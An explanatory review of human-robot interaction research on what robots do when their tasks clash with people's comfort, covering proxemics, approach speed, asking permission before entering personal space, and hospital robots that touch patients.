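# When a robot's task conflicts with human comfort: what robots should do and what studies have found

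## The conflict and the terms used to study it

Robots that carry, clean, guide and deliver now work among people in hospitals, shops, stations and streets. Sometimes a robot cannot do its job without coming closer to a person than they like, or making them move or wait. This is a goal conflict, a situation in which no action available to the robot fully satisfies both its task and what the person wants. Most research on the subject belongs to social navigation, the branch of robotics that studies how robots can move among people in ways they find acceptable.

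Suppose a humanoid robot has to hold out a tray to someone in a chair, and the person can reach the tray only if the robot stops 1.10 m away. *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how close people let such a robot come. A robot 1.18 m tall walked straight at each of 41 seated volunteers at 0.4 m/s, and the volunteer pressed a mouse button when it reached the limit of what they found comfortable. With its arms stretched out in front, the robot would have to stop 1.47 m away to respect that limit in four approaches out of five. At 1.10 m it would overstep the limit in about 36 per cent of approaches. Lowering the arms reduces the four-out-of-five distance to 0.88 m, but the robot cannot do that while holding out a tray. It therefore has to stop too far away for the person to reach the tray or come close enough to make roughly one person in three uncomfortable.

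The mean stopping distance in that posture was about 98 cm, so most people would not mind a robot at 1.10 m. But the robot cannot tell beforehand whether the person in the chair is one of them.

A robot's task always serves somebody, such as a café owner or customer who wants a tray delivered, or an employer who wants a floor clean by six. When the robot backs off, that person loses time or money. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, give the example of a hospital robot taking an emergency drug to a doctor, where arriving matters more than being polite. The person in the robot's way may be its user, who benefits from the approach, or a bystander, who gets nothing from it and never agreed to meet a robot. Experiments mostly recruit volunteers, and those in Gao's study could stop the robot by pressing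 a button, which bystanders usually can't do.

Roboticists often use "conflict" more narrowly. In *Conflict Avoidance in Social Navigation*, a survey of 112 papers, Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2024) define it as a situation in which a robot and a pedestrian (or another robot) will collide unless at least one of them changes direction or speed. They consider conflict partly subjective, since a person may expect a collision that was never going to happen. They also distinguish prevention (steering clear of likely conflicts) from resolution (changing course once a conflict is imminent), but admit that the line between the two is hard to draw formally. By this definition, the robot with the tray is not in a conflict, because it will stop well short of the chair. A goal conflict can exist without any risk of collision, and it can continue after a collision has been avoided, as when a pedestrian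 who jumped aside is unhurt but still annoyed.

### How much room people want

The anthropologist Edward Hall coined the word proxemics for the study of the distances people keep from each other. Hall described four zones around a person, which the review *Evaluation of Socially-Aware Robot Navigation* sets out with their functions:

| Zone | Distance | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | under 0.45 m | intimate interactions |
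| Personal | 0.45–1.2 m | friendly interactions |
| Social | 1.2–3.6 m | buffer for coexistence |
| Public | over 3.6 m | public interactions |

Hall's "personal" zone is one band of distances, whereas personal space, in the sense that matters for robots, is the whole area around a person that others cannot enter without causing discomfort. Its edge need not match any of Hall's zone boundaries. Hall reported that most of the people he based his distances on were healthy business professionals from the northeastern seaboard of the United States. Robot software uses these distances nonetheless. For example, in *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments*, Ribeiro and Moreno (2023) let a robot shrink its model of the space in front of a person it has to approach, but keep the model at least 0.45 m wide. Hall thought culture was important, but recent work has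 almost entirely dropped it. *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2026) reviewed 39 experimental studies from 2020 to 2025 and found none that tested culture.

For robots, the measured distances mostly fall inside Hall's personal zone. Gao's seated volunteers stopped the robot at 62 to 66 cm on average when its arms hung down. Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid drove past them at nine distances from 50 to 130 cm. Comfort on a seven-point scale averaged 4.12 at 50 cm and 6.65 at 110 cm, and beyond 90 cm an extra 10 cm made no significant difference. They describe the relation with a curve,

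$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the closest distance, $a_0$ sets how high comfort finally climbs above the bottom of the scale, and $\sigma$ sets how much room it takes to get there. The curve is smooth, so it contains no natural boundary. Neggers and colleagues picked a rating of 6 as acceptable, a choice they call arbitrary, and it gave them a distance of 80 cm.

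That 80 cm is the distance from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. The gap between their edges is about 36 cm. The same pass is therefore in Hall's personal zone by the first measure and in his intimate zone by the second, and studies differ in which measure they use. Gao and colleagues measured from the robot's centre to the centre of the chair, which also complicates their main result. When the robot fully extended its arms, its hands were 45 cm in front of its chest, but the stopping distance increased by only 31 to 36 cm. The hands therefore ended up roughly 10 cm nearer to the person than the chest had been with the arms down.

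Speed has the most consistent effect. In a second experiment, with an industrial robot moving at 0.35 to 1.7 m/s, Neggers and colleagues found that comfort was generally lower at higher speeds. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), 32 people met a robot head-on in a hallway, and comfort on a five-point scale averaged 4.04 when it drove at 1.4 m/s and 3.56 at 2.8 m/s. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) analysed recordings from public places on three continents and found that the room pedestrians left grew roughly in proportion to the robot's speed, while the speed of other pedestrians hardly mattered. Mirsky and colleagues cite an older finding that people are most comfortable with a robot moving at about 0.25 to 0.38 m/s,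 well below the 1 m/s they give for walking. The review *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation* lists passing too slowly, as well as excessive speed, among the causes of discomfort.

The evidence on direction is more mixed. Neggers's participants rated a robot that came from behind and overtook them at 4.55, against 5.51 for one that came towards them. Earlier work from the same Eindhoven group, *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, found that a robot passing behind a person is less comfortable than one passing in front, especially if it is a humanoid. Yet Nahum and colleagues report that some studies find people want more space in front, while others find they want more behind. People may want more space in front because eye contact makes a frontal approach more intense, and more behind because they cannot see what is coming. For robots that pass without stopping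 to interact, the Eindhoven results suggest treating the rear as the more sensitive side.

Height and appearance are fairly weak guides to how much room people give a robot. People often give taller or more humanlike robots more room, according to *SensHRPS* (2025), but only one of Nahum's 39 studies varied robot height. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies in which broad classes of appearance, like gender, had small or inconsistent effects. They also cite work in which people who had met the robot before let it stand closer, so familiarity does seem to help. But it takes more than a few minutes, since average comfort did not rise over five consecutive encounters with Jafari's robot.

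A circle does not fit this evidence, and later researchers have drawn personal space as an egg with its large end in front, an ellipse, or a lopsided shape that is smaller on the person's dominant side. Personal space probably also varies with height. In *Beyond the Plane*, Ribeiro and Macharet (2025) add a vertical dimension, with discomfort at its maximum of 1.0 near the head, 0.59 at the torso and 0.46 at the hips. They based these values on the pressure each body region can bear, taken from a safety specification for industrial robots, and assumed that people most want to keep clear the regions that are more easily hurt. They did not ask people how they felt. Studies of drones could test the idea, but their results disagree. Among those that Ribeiro and Macharet list, some found no preference about height, one found that people went closer to a drone at 1.2 m than at 1.8 m, and others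 found a preference for drones at 1.9 to 3 m.

### Safety, perceived safety and comfort

A robot can bother a person without endangering them, so physical safety, perceived safety and comfort need separate names. Physical safety is how unlikely the robot is to injure someone. Engineers secure it with hard constraints (limits the software may never break) and with standards such as those for factory robots. Perceived safety is how safe the person feels. Comfort is the absence of annoyance, stress or unease, whether or not there is any danger.

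Neggers's second experiment shows that people can be physically safe and still uncomfortable. A line of tape on the floor separated the walkers from the robot's half of the room, and nobody was allowed to cross it. Participants still felt less comfortable when the robot passed close by or at speed. At the closest starting distance, they also drifted further away from the robot's path than at the others, although the tape already protected them. A person can also be comfortable while in danger, for example when absorbed in a phone in front of a robot whose brakes have failed.

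Perceived safety and comfort are harder to distinguish, but the results for the slowest speed in that experiment suggest how they can differ. People rated that speed, 0.35 m/s, best when the robot passed at 60 cm, but preferred 0.8 m/s at wider distances. Neggers and colleagues suspect that participants disliked waiting for the slow robot to finish its run, or could not see why it was moving so slowly. If so, the robot irritated people without frightening them, and more distance would not have helped.

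Questionnaires often combine safety and comfort in a single item. Jafari's scale ran from 1 for the most dangerous interaction to 5 for the most comfortable. *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation* (2023) asks people whether the robot "maintained a safe and comfortable distance at all times", which is hard to answer for someone who felt safe but crowded.

### What the robot can do

A robot in a goal conflict has seven broad options. They run here from the least imposing on the person to the most:

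1. Give up. The robot abandons the task or hands it to a human worker.
2. Wait until the person has moved or finished.
3. Make a detour, if there is another way round.
4. Ask, and accept a refusal.
5. Explain and proceed. Francis and colleagues picture a robot in a narrow hallway that has to enter someone's personal space and says "excuse me" as it does so.
6. Command the person to move.
7. Proceed silently and leave the person to react.

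The first three are forms of yielding, in which the robot gives up priority, and this disadvantages whoever sent it. From asking onwards, the robot shows some assertiveness, meaning that it openly pursues its own priority without threatening anyone. At the far end, the person has neither a say nor a warning. The order is rough. A command tells people what is coming, but it can also provoke reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. A robot that silently passes at a generous distance may not bother anyone. Waiting doesn't help people if the robot blocks a corridor while it waits.

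Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, lean towards having the robot yield. Their socially aware robot puts human safety first, keeps disturbance and confusion low, shows where it intends to go, and resolves conflicts "in a social manner, potentially compromising its own task". They observe that most existing research deals with the first three properties and leaves out conflict resolution, because it requires the robot to understand what people intend and to negotiate with them. Navigation research has therefore paid the least attention to how much of its task a robot should sacrifice, and for whom.

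### How studies measure the outcome

Whether a robot's response worked depends on which outcome the researcher measures. Compliance means that people did what the robot asked, though many studies record only whether they say they would. Acceptance is how far people approve of the robot's behaviour, and trust is their willingness to rely on it when it could fail them. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. They measure distance with sensors or a stop button, and lost time with a clock. One outcome can change without the others. For example, a person who steps aside for a rude robot has complied but may never accept it. Of Nahum's 39 studies, 23 measured distance, 11 comfort and only 3 trust, so there is much more evidence about how far people stand from a robot than about what they think of it afterwards.

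Even two measures of the same encounter can give different results. Gao and colleagues ran every robot approach in two rooms, one 5 m wide and one 2.5 m wide. In the narrow room, people reported slightly less comfort and their pupils widened more, but they did not stop the robot detectably earlier. A planner based only on stopping distance would therefore have treated the two rooms the same.

Comfort ratings also depend on what came just before. Average comfort was 5.64 when Neggers's humanoid passed a little closer on each trial, and 6.19 when it passed at the same distances but a little farther away each time. People seem to have judged each pass against the last one, so a comfort score from such an experiment depends on the order of the passes as well as the distance.

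The setting matters at least as much. Thirty of the 39 studies in Nahum's review took place in laboratories and two outdoors. Video and animation are cheap and give every viewer the same encounter. *Metrics vs Surveys* (2025) had 70 people in Italy, Spain and France judge a robot's behaviour from two-dimensional animations of encounters staged with a real robot. An animation shows speed and distance well, but it doesn't convey the robot's bulk or noise, and 29 of Gao's 41 participants named the sound of the approach as a reason for stopping the robot when they did. Virtual reality gives people the sense of a body nearby, but they know the robot cannot hit them, and distances in a virtual room may not match those in a real one.

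In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden or unannounced operator controls a robot that seems to act by itself. Jafari's participants believed their robot was autonomous, but a person steered it around them by remote control. The method lets researchers test behaviour that software cannot yet produce. However, participants were reacting to a human's judgement of when to swerve, which may be better than the robot's. This could be one reason why Jafari and colleagues disagree with Neggers about sideways distance. Neggers found that comfort kept rising with distance or levelled off, whereas Jafari's ratings peaked at around 0.75 to 1.0 m and then dipped. The dip rests on few cases and the overall correlation was not significant, so Neggers's more tightly controlled result is safer to use.

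Field studies can observe people who have not volunteered or been given instructions. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues found that pedestrians left a moving robot about 0.23 m more room than they left each other when there was space, but only about 0.05 m more in denser crowds. They turned and changed speed around the robot much as they did around people. The study did not question the pedestrians, and position data alone cannot show whether they left a smaller gap in crowds because they minded the robot less or because they had nowhere else to go. In the study's main dataset, from the streets of Lausanne, the robot also carried a rider, so some pedestrians may have been making way for the rider.

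## A robot that must come closer than a seated person wants

The robot with the tray could stop out of reach, come too close, or stop at the edge of the person's space and ask to come nearer. *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) tested whether people trust a robot more when it asks, and whether it helps to tell them why it has to approach.

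### Asking and explaining at a taped line

Twenty volunteers aged 23 to 70 took part, one at a time. Each sat at a small table inside an area outlined in red tape, about 1 m from the chair. The experimenters said that the tape marked the volunteer's comfort zone and that no robot should cross it. The volunteer then began a join-the-dots puzzle. After about seven seconds, Pepper, a talking humanoid robot 1.2 m tall, approached diagonally from 2 m outside the line. Its task was to scan the puzzle, which required it to stop about 0.5 m from the person. An experimenter controlled the robot, which makes this a Wizard-of-Oz study.

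Everyone went through four versions of the encounter, in one of four orders:

| | Robot does not explain | Robot explains |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot asks** | At the line: "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" | At the line: it needs information for its next task and has to move closer to collect it. Then the same question. |
| **Robot does not ask** | Crosses without comment. | Crosses, and only then says that it "had to move closer" to collect information for its next task. |

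Once inside the line, the robot always said "Please hold up your paper" and backed away after the scan. The volunteers then rated six statements on a five-point scale, including whether the robot reacted unpredictably and whether they could trust it with their safety and comfort. Welzel and colleagues averaged the six ratings into a trust score.

Asking raised trust (F(1, 19) = 23.84, p < 0.001). The F value compares the effect of asking with how much that effect varied between volunteers, and p is the chance of an F value at least this large if asking had no effect. Explaining had no detectable effect on trust (F(1, 19) = 0.49, p = 0.491) and did not detectably change the effect of asking (F(1, 19) = 1.84, p = 0.19). Trust was higher in both versions where the robot asked than in either version where it did not.

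One of the published figures is wrong or mislabelled. Welzel and colleagues give the size of the asking effect as a partial eta squared of 0.239. This is the share of the variation in trust that asking accounts for, once the other factors and the lasting differences between people have been set aside. It follows directly from the F value and its degrees of freedom:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{F \times df_1}{F \times df_1 + df_2} = \frac{23.84}{23.84 + 19} \approx 0.56$$

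The effect sizes reported for explaining and for the interaction are also too low. They are 0.001 and 0.003, but the F values imply about 0.025 and 0.09. Perhaps the software reported generalised eta squared, a related measure that is smaller because it counts differences between people as part of the total variation. The finding that asking matters holds either way. But the paper gives no average trust scores, so it's unclear by how many points a question from the robot changed trust.

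### What the volunteers said about it

In short interviews afterwards, most volunteers said the robot was more trustworthy when it asked. Many attributed this to having control. One compared the robot to a person standing in the doorway and asking to come in. Three said being asked mattered more when they were concentrating, because the robot startled them if it didn't ask.

Other volunteers talked about respect. One said "I was offended" after the robot crossed first and explained afterwards, and had hesitated to show it the puzzle. Another felt that the robot was testing limits. Three found it ruder or "sassier" when it did not ask. Some heard a different tone of voice, although only the wording had changed.

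When the robot crossed the line without speaking, people were more confused than frightened. One volunteer expected no harm from the robot but was surprised, having assumed it would always stay outside the line. Two who already knew Pepper said their trust did not depend on whether it asked.

Some volunteers trusted the robot more when they knew its reason for coming closer, while two thought the task too simple to need an explanation. The main complaint was about timing. One volunteer found no comfort in an explanation given after the robot had crossed the line, saying "either it has to do it before it crosses or not at all". The same person thought a reason given beforehand could raise trust even if the robot then came closer without waiting for an answer. Another suggested the robot stop at the line, say what it needed, and come nearer in steps.

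### The effect of the announced rule

The experimenters had said that no robot should cross the tape, so a robot that crossed without asking broke a stated rule as well as coming close. Asking first gave the person a chance to lift the rule. The trust score was bound to reflect this, since one of its six statements was about unpredictable behaviour. A volunteer who did not mind the distance could still have given the robot a lower score for breaking the rule.

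It isn't clear how many of Welzel's volunteers minded how close Pepper came, because the tape was in the same place for everyone and nobody measured where each person's discomfort began. Gao's robot was almost the same height as Pepper. With its arms down, it could come about as close as Pepper did before the average seated volunteer stopped it. Some of Welzel's volunteers might not have minded Pepper's approach if nobody had mentioned a line.

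People can react quite mildly when a robot comes close and no rule has been announced. In *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021), 85 people stood searching a "Where's Waldo" poster while either a 1.4 m tall robot or a person came up very close beside them. Coders scored videos of their reactions, such as anxious looks, smiles and steps away. Total reaction scores averaged 9.71 with the robot and 11.26 with the person, and negative emotional reactions were also milder with the robot. Joosse and colleagues suggest that people may not expect a robot to know better, or that the noise of its motors had warned them. The robot never asked permission, so the experiment cannot show that asking is unnecessary.

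A study about personal data gives better evidence that asking matters even when the robot breaks no rule. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2025) showed 200 people online four videos of a robot assisting in a coaching session. The viewers knew that the client had already agreed to let the robot use data from an activity tracker. In two videos, the robot still asked the client beforehand which findings it could share with the coach. Trust in those videos averaged 4.46 and 4.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.96 and 4.10 in the other two. Telling the client more about what the robot had inferred made no clear difference without the chance to refuse. The findings included a guess about the client's sex life, which probably made permission seem more important than it would for a scan of a puzzle. Still, the study makes it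 less likely that Welzel's result depends entirely on the tape.

The question "Can I proceed and cross the comfort line?" gives the person a choice, but it also warns them and is polite. Welzel and colleagues did not test a robot that announced its approach and came without waiting for a reply, so their experiment cannot separate the value of having a choice from the value of a warning.

The experiment's sample and design also limit the result. Twenty people, many of them researchers, students or administrators, met one small robot that most of them found cute or friendly-looking. They said a larger or heavier robot would have frightened them more when it crossed without permission, so asking may matter more for big robots, but the experiment didn't test one. Each volunteer also saw the robot both ask and not ask. The order varied, but volunteers could still compare the two, and a robot that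 crosses without asking probably seems ruder to someone who has just seen it ask.

### Explaining before and after

Explanations could still be useful despite Welzel's result. When the robot asked, people already knew from the question what it was about to do, and the explanation added only the reason. When it did not ask, the explanation came too late to prepare them. The experiment did not test an early explanation without a question. It could also have missed a modest benefit, because with 20 people a comparison of this kind has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. However, the versions with an explanation did not score detectably higher on trust, even though one of the six trust statements was about whether the robot's explanation was helpful, which should have favoured them.

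Work on other machines suggests that the timing of an explanation matters. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) compared automated vehicles that explained an action beforehand, afterwards or not at all. Only the explanation beforehand increased trust. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, found that people trusted a robot more, and thought it more intelligent, when it predicted and explained a problem in advance than when it explained a failure afterwards. Neither study involved a robot entering anyone's personal space, but both findings are consistent with what Welzel's volunteers said in the interviews.

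The reason a robot gives in a late explanation may also matter. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had 44 students play a military game in which a guide, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led them close to an explosion. Afterwards the guide said either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger. Ratings of its benevolence, meaning how much it had the player's interests at heart, rose from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 after it reported an error. After it reported a choice, they fell from 3.2 to 2.7, although ratings of its ability recovered somewhat. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot.

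Pepper's late explanation also described a choice, telling people that the robot had known about the line and had put its task first. In Welzel's data, trust was slightly lower when the robot crossed and then explained than when it crossed and said nothing, but the difference was far from significant. Kox and colleagues had no group that received no explanation, so they could not test whether silence would have been better. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, also found that a breach of integrity damaged moral trust more than a failure of competence did. An explanation that presents an apparent mistake as a deliberate decision could therefore damage trust further.

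*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly contradicts this finding. In its firefighting game, a robot teammate refused to come when the player called it. It told 19 players only that it was busy, and told another 19 that it first had to help someone leave the building. Trust fell at once in both groups, from about 8 out of 10 to 4.26 without the reason and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had recovered to 7.89 among players who had heard the reason, but only to 6.21 among the others. Welzel's volunteers gave their ratings right after each encounter, so those ratings would not have shown a benefit that took time to appear.

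Two things weaken this as evidence for explaining late. Webb's robot had a reason most people would accept, since somebody else needed it more, whereas Pepper only needed information for its next task. Also, scores on a longer trust questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, fell by nearly the same amount in both groups, 5.79 points with the reason and 6.35 without. An explanation during or after an intrusion may help people get over it, but there is little sign that it prevents the damage.

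### The argument for asking

The case for asking permission rests on five claims:

1. People differ in how close they will let a robot come, and the robot cannot tell beforehand who minds.
2. People trust a robot more when they decide whether it comes closer.
3. Their answer reflects what they want.
4. The robot can accept a refusal.
5. Asking costs less than intruding.

If all of these hold, a robot should ask before it enters a seated person's space.

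The claim that people differ in how close they want a robot to come is the best supported, because of Gao's stopping distances. Any fixed distance will be too close for some people or needlessly far for others, but if the robot asks, each person can choose.

Welzel's and Nilgar's results support the claim about trust, and so does a study of robot arms worn on the back. In *SRL Proxemics* (Zhou, Takashita and colleagues, 2026), 18 people did handover and sorting tasks with the arms. In one round the arms followed a fixed script, and in the other they followed rules the wearer had set, such as how near they could come to the head. Median trust was 5.42 out of 7 with the wearer's own rules and 4.18 with the script. With the wearer's rules, skin conductance, a sign of arousal, was also lower when an arm entered the space near the body. The rules made no detectable difference during handovers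 or when the arm withdrew, so setting them seems to matter most when an arm approaches. Part of the gain may have come from practice, since people tried out and refined their rules before the tasks.

More trust is not always better, though. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review, points out that trust should also reflect how reliably a robot performs. One of Welzel's volunteers said that a friendly manner helps to build trust, as it does between people, but a friendly robot can still have bad brakes or faulty sensors. Comfort and a sense of control are therefore better reasons for a robot to ask than a higher trust score.

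People may say yes out of politeness, so their answers may not reflect what they want. An experimenter and an assistant were in the room with Welzel's volunteers, who knew that the experiment was about the robot's approach and may have felt that refusing would spoil it. Zhou's participants had a stop button within reach, and nobody pressed it, although several said afterwards that some approaches had felt "too close" or "a bit scary". They put up with these approaches because they did not think the arm was out of control. A robot could make refusing easier by including an alternative in its question, such as "Should I come closer, or would you rather hold out the paper?"

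Whether a robot can accept a refusal depends on the task. Pepper could have waited until the puzzle was finished, or the person could have held the sheet out across the line. A robot with a tray could call a waiter. The experiments provide almost no evidence about what happens after a person refuses. Welzel's volunteers were free to refuse, but the paper does not report how many did or what the robot did next. One volunteer recalled that the robot "asked and then went back", which could describe a refusal or just the normal retreat after a scan. In Nilgar's videos, the client always agreed to share everything. If Welzel's volunteers nearly always agreed too, the benefits of asking come from encounters in which asking only delayed the robot by a few seconds. We don't know how often real users would refuse or how much work would then go undone.

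Asking also becomes more disruptive the more often a robot does it, even if the question is welcome at first. Welzel's volunteers each heard the question only twice, yet one said that in daily life people should be able to turn the explanations off. *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) compared two strategies for when a robot steps in to help, and participants did not consistently prefer either one. Some found frequent interventions overbearing, while others found them companionable. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants who were asked about robotic furniture for older people's homes often wanted it to get confirmation before it moved or closed a drawer. But they welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or when the task was routine, such as taking medication.

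Asking permission in advance could avoid most interruptions. Zhou's participants set their rules once, and the arms followed them without asking each time. But of Nilgar's 200 viewers, 99 wanted the robot to ask only before the coaching session, 100 wanted it to ask both before and during, and one wanted it to ask only during. The viewers also wanted a say over particular findings, even though the client had already agreed to share the data in general. A sensible compromise for a robot that approaches the same person every day would be to ask at first, remember the answer, and ask again when something changes, such as a closer approach or a new task. No experiment has tested this over weeks with a robot that comes close to people.

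Asking can also make a machine seem less capable. Participants in *Look Who's Talking Now* thought a vehicle that asked for permission was less intelligent than one that explained its action beforehand. Zhou's participants rated the scripted arms as more intelligent than those that followed their own rules, but they trusted the scripted arms less and felt less safe with them. When a robot is half a metre from someone's face, making that person feel safe surely matters more than seeming intelligent.

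Finally, some tasks are too urgent for the robot to wait for an answer. Francis's hospital robot with an emergency drug should not stop to ask a visitor whether it may squeeze past the chair. If the robot is going to come closer whatever the person says, a question is misleading, and asking and then ignoring a no would probably offend people more than not asking. The robot should instead say what it is about to do and why, early enough for the person to prepare, and then come closer.

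## Hospital robots that touch patients or interrupt staff

A robot that washes, lifts or examines a patient has to enter their personal space and touch them. In *Touched by a robot* (2011), Chen, King and colleagues found that people responded slightly worse when the robot told them beforehand that it was going to touch them. Courier robots don't touch anyone, but they have to interrupt hospital staff to deliver on time, and some staff have resented this enough to kick the robots.

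### A robotic nurse wipes a forearm

*An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (2013) gives the fullest account of the touch experiment. Fifty-six students aged 18 to 29 lay, one at a time, on a bed in a simulated hospital room. Beside the bed stood Cody, a two-armed robot with a towel on the flat plate that served as its hand. Cody stayed still for two minutes, then took about seven seconds to lower the towel onto the student's forearm. It wiped 14 cm one way and 14 cm back, pressing about as hard as a 250 g weight would, and withdrew. The robot did this by itself while an experimenter sat ready with a stop button.

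The movement was the same for everyone. The robot's words differed in purpose and timing, and each student heard only one of four versions:

| | Before the touch | After the touch |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleaning** | "I am going to rub your arm. I am going to clean you." | "I have rubbed your arm. I have cleaned you." |
| **Comforting** | "Everything will be all right, you are doing well." | The same words |

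Afterwards the students rated their mood, their arousal (from calm to excited) and how much they agreed with statements about the touch. A sensor on two fingers recorded skin conductance throughout.

Students were more accepting of the touch when its purpose was cleaning. Of the 28 students in the comforting versions, 10 agreed that they would have preferred the robot not to touch their arm, compared with 1 of the 28 in the cleaning versions (F(1, 52) = 9.01, p = 0.004). Students also rated the cleaning touch as more necessary, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 2.9 for the comforting touch. Charles Kemp, who led the laboratory, told R&D World that studies of human nurses had found much the same pattern, with patients accepting a touch that serves a task and feeling less at ease with one meant to comfort them.

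Clarity may explain part of this result. The robot told students what its arm was doing in the cleaning versions but never mentioned touch in the comforting ones. Students in the comforting versions were somewhat more confused about why the robot was touching them (3.8 against 3.0 out of 7), although the difference was not quite significant. Chen and colleagues also excluded six of their 63 recruits for not understanding the robot's purpose. A hospital cannot exclude patients who misunderstand the robot, and they may be the ones who most mind being touched by it.

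The experiment does not show that robots should never try to comfort people. Chen and colleagues cite a Japanese study in which people worked longer at a dull task, and found the robot friendlier, when it wiped their hand. That robot was small and cute, and people sat looking down at it. It also asked them to take its hand first, so they began the contact.

### Why the warning did not help

Students who heard the robot speak before it touched them responded less favourably on nine of the eleven measures, although Chen and colleagues had expected a spoken warning to make the touch more welcome. These students felt more aroused, were in a less positive mood (25.1 against 30.0 on a scale from 10 to 50) and more strongly preferred that the robot not touch them. Only the difference in arousal remained statistically significant after correction for testing eleven measures. The other differences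 might not appear in a repeat of the experiment.

The voice itself may have been the problem, since it broke a long silence. Of the 21 students who wanted it changed, 13 had heard it before the touch. Three students said it had startled them, including one who called it a "thundering voice".

The students who heard nothing beforehand still had some warning, because they could watch the arm coming for seven seconds. Their skin conductance rose as the arm approached, about as much as it rose in the other students when the robot spoke. It rose again at the moment of contact in all four versions. The experiment therefore compared a sudden voice with a slow, visible reach, and did not test a touch that came without any notice.

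Half of the spoken "warnings" also said nothing about touch. They told students that everything would be all right, which may have given them a new reason to worry when they saw a metal arm come down. The effect of speaking first did not detectably differ between the cleaning and comforting versions, but with 14 students in each, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

When asked how to make the encounter more comfortable, 15 students still suggested a warning, including 11 of the 28 who had not received one. A robot could start talking well before the touch, in a quieter voice, and then reach slowly where the patient can see its arm. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar approach but did not test it.

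### What the students had agreed to

The students had consented to an experiment with a robot and had learned from a script that "undesirable contact" was a risk. But nobody told them that the robot would touch them deliberately, and the robot never asked permission. Unlike a warning, a request lets people prevent a touch as well as prepare for it. Chen's results therefore do not contradict the taped-line experiment, in which trust rose when the robot asked.

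When the experimenters repeated the procedure, the students came closer to informed agreement because they now knew exactly what the robot would do. All 56 let it wipe them again, including the 11 who had just written that they would have preferred no touch. Those 11 may have complied because refusing would have spoiled the session.

The setting also made it awkward to refuse. The experimenters had asked each student to keep one arm between two lines of tape and to face a camera, and the student did not control the stop button. One student worried about doing something wrong after being told not to move. Patients may find it even harder to object, because they depend on the staff who sent the robot.

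Chen's experiment shows that healthy young volunteers, most of them engineering students, will tolerate a gentle and apparently useful touch on the forearm that they did not ask for. It provides little evidence about how patients would react to a robot giving them a bed bath. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which older patients found nurses' touches on the face and leg uncomfortable, and they expect the purpose of a touch to matter more on sensitive parts of the body.

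### How much human involvement people want

Patients might accept a robot's touch more readily if a doctor is controlling it. Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Acceptance of Remote Assistive Robots* by surveying 166 visitors to a museum in Munich and a robot centre in Garmisch-Partenkirchen. The visitors, aged 18 to 83, heard a talk about GARMI, a humanoid care robot that can work on its own or be controlled remotely by a doctor. They then rated what they would let it do, from 1 ("I would never do it") to 5 ("I would immediately do it").

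| What the robot would do | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Take the person's pulse at the wrist | 4.50 |
| Listen to their chest, with a doctor in control | 4.43 |
| Listen to their chest by itself | 4.34 |
| Bring medicines in their packaging | 4.31 |
| Grip their forearm with both hands | 4.26 |
| Exercise their arm, with or without a doctor in control | about 4.2 |
| Bring medicines they cannot identify | 2.81 |
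| Shave their face | 2.43 |

Remote control by a doctor made no significant difference to either the arm exercises or the chest examination. Nertinger and colleagues suspect that the way they introduced the robot affected this result. Visitors had all watched videos of a person steering GARMI, so they may have assumed that someone would be supervising it even when it worked by itself.

Being able to check the medicines mattered far more. Nertinger and colleagues treat this as a preference for keeping a human in the loop, but the human here was the patient, who read the packet. People seem to have cared more about being able to catch a mistake before it harmed them than about who moved the robot's arm.

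The ratings also fit Chen's finding about purpose. Visitors were slightly more willing to let the robot hold their wrist to take a pulse than grip their forearm for no stated reason. The two items also differed in body part and number of hands, so the comparison is only weak evidence that purpose mattered.

These visitors were not patients, and the robot touched none of them. They had also shown an interest in robots by coming to the booth or booking a visit. People who are willing to let a robot help may still prefer a person. Nertinger and colleagues cite an earlier study that offered people the choice. Only 12 per cent preferred a robot for basic needs such as eating, bathing and using the toilet, compared with 50 per cent for chores such as shopping and housekeeping.

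The review *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) objects that developers often design assistive robots around caregivers' needs. It also warns that lifting robots could reduce care to handling bodies and damage patients' self-respect. A worker interviewed for *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022) said that for many people the caregiver "is their human connection". Even a robot that washes patients well might deprive some of them of their only conversation that day.

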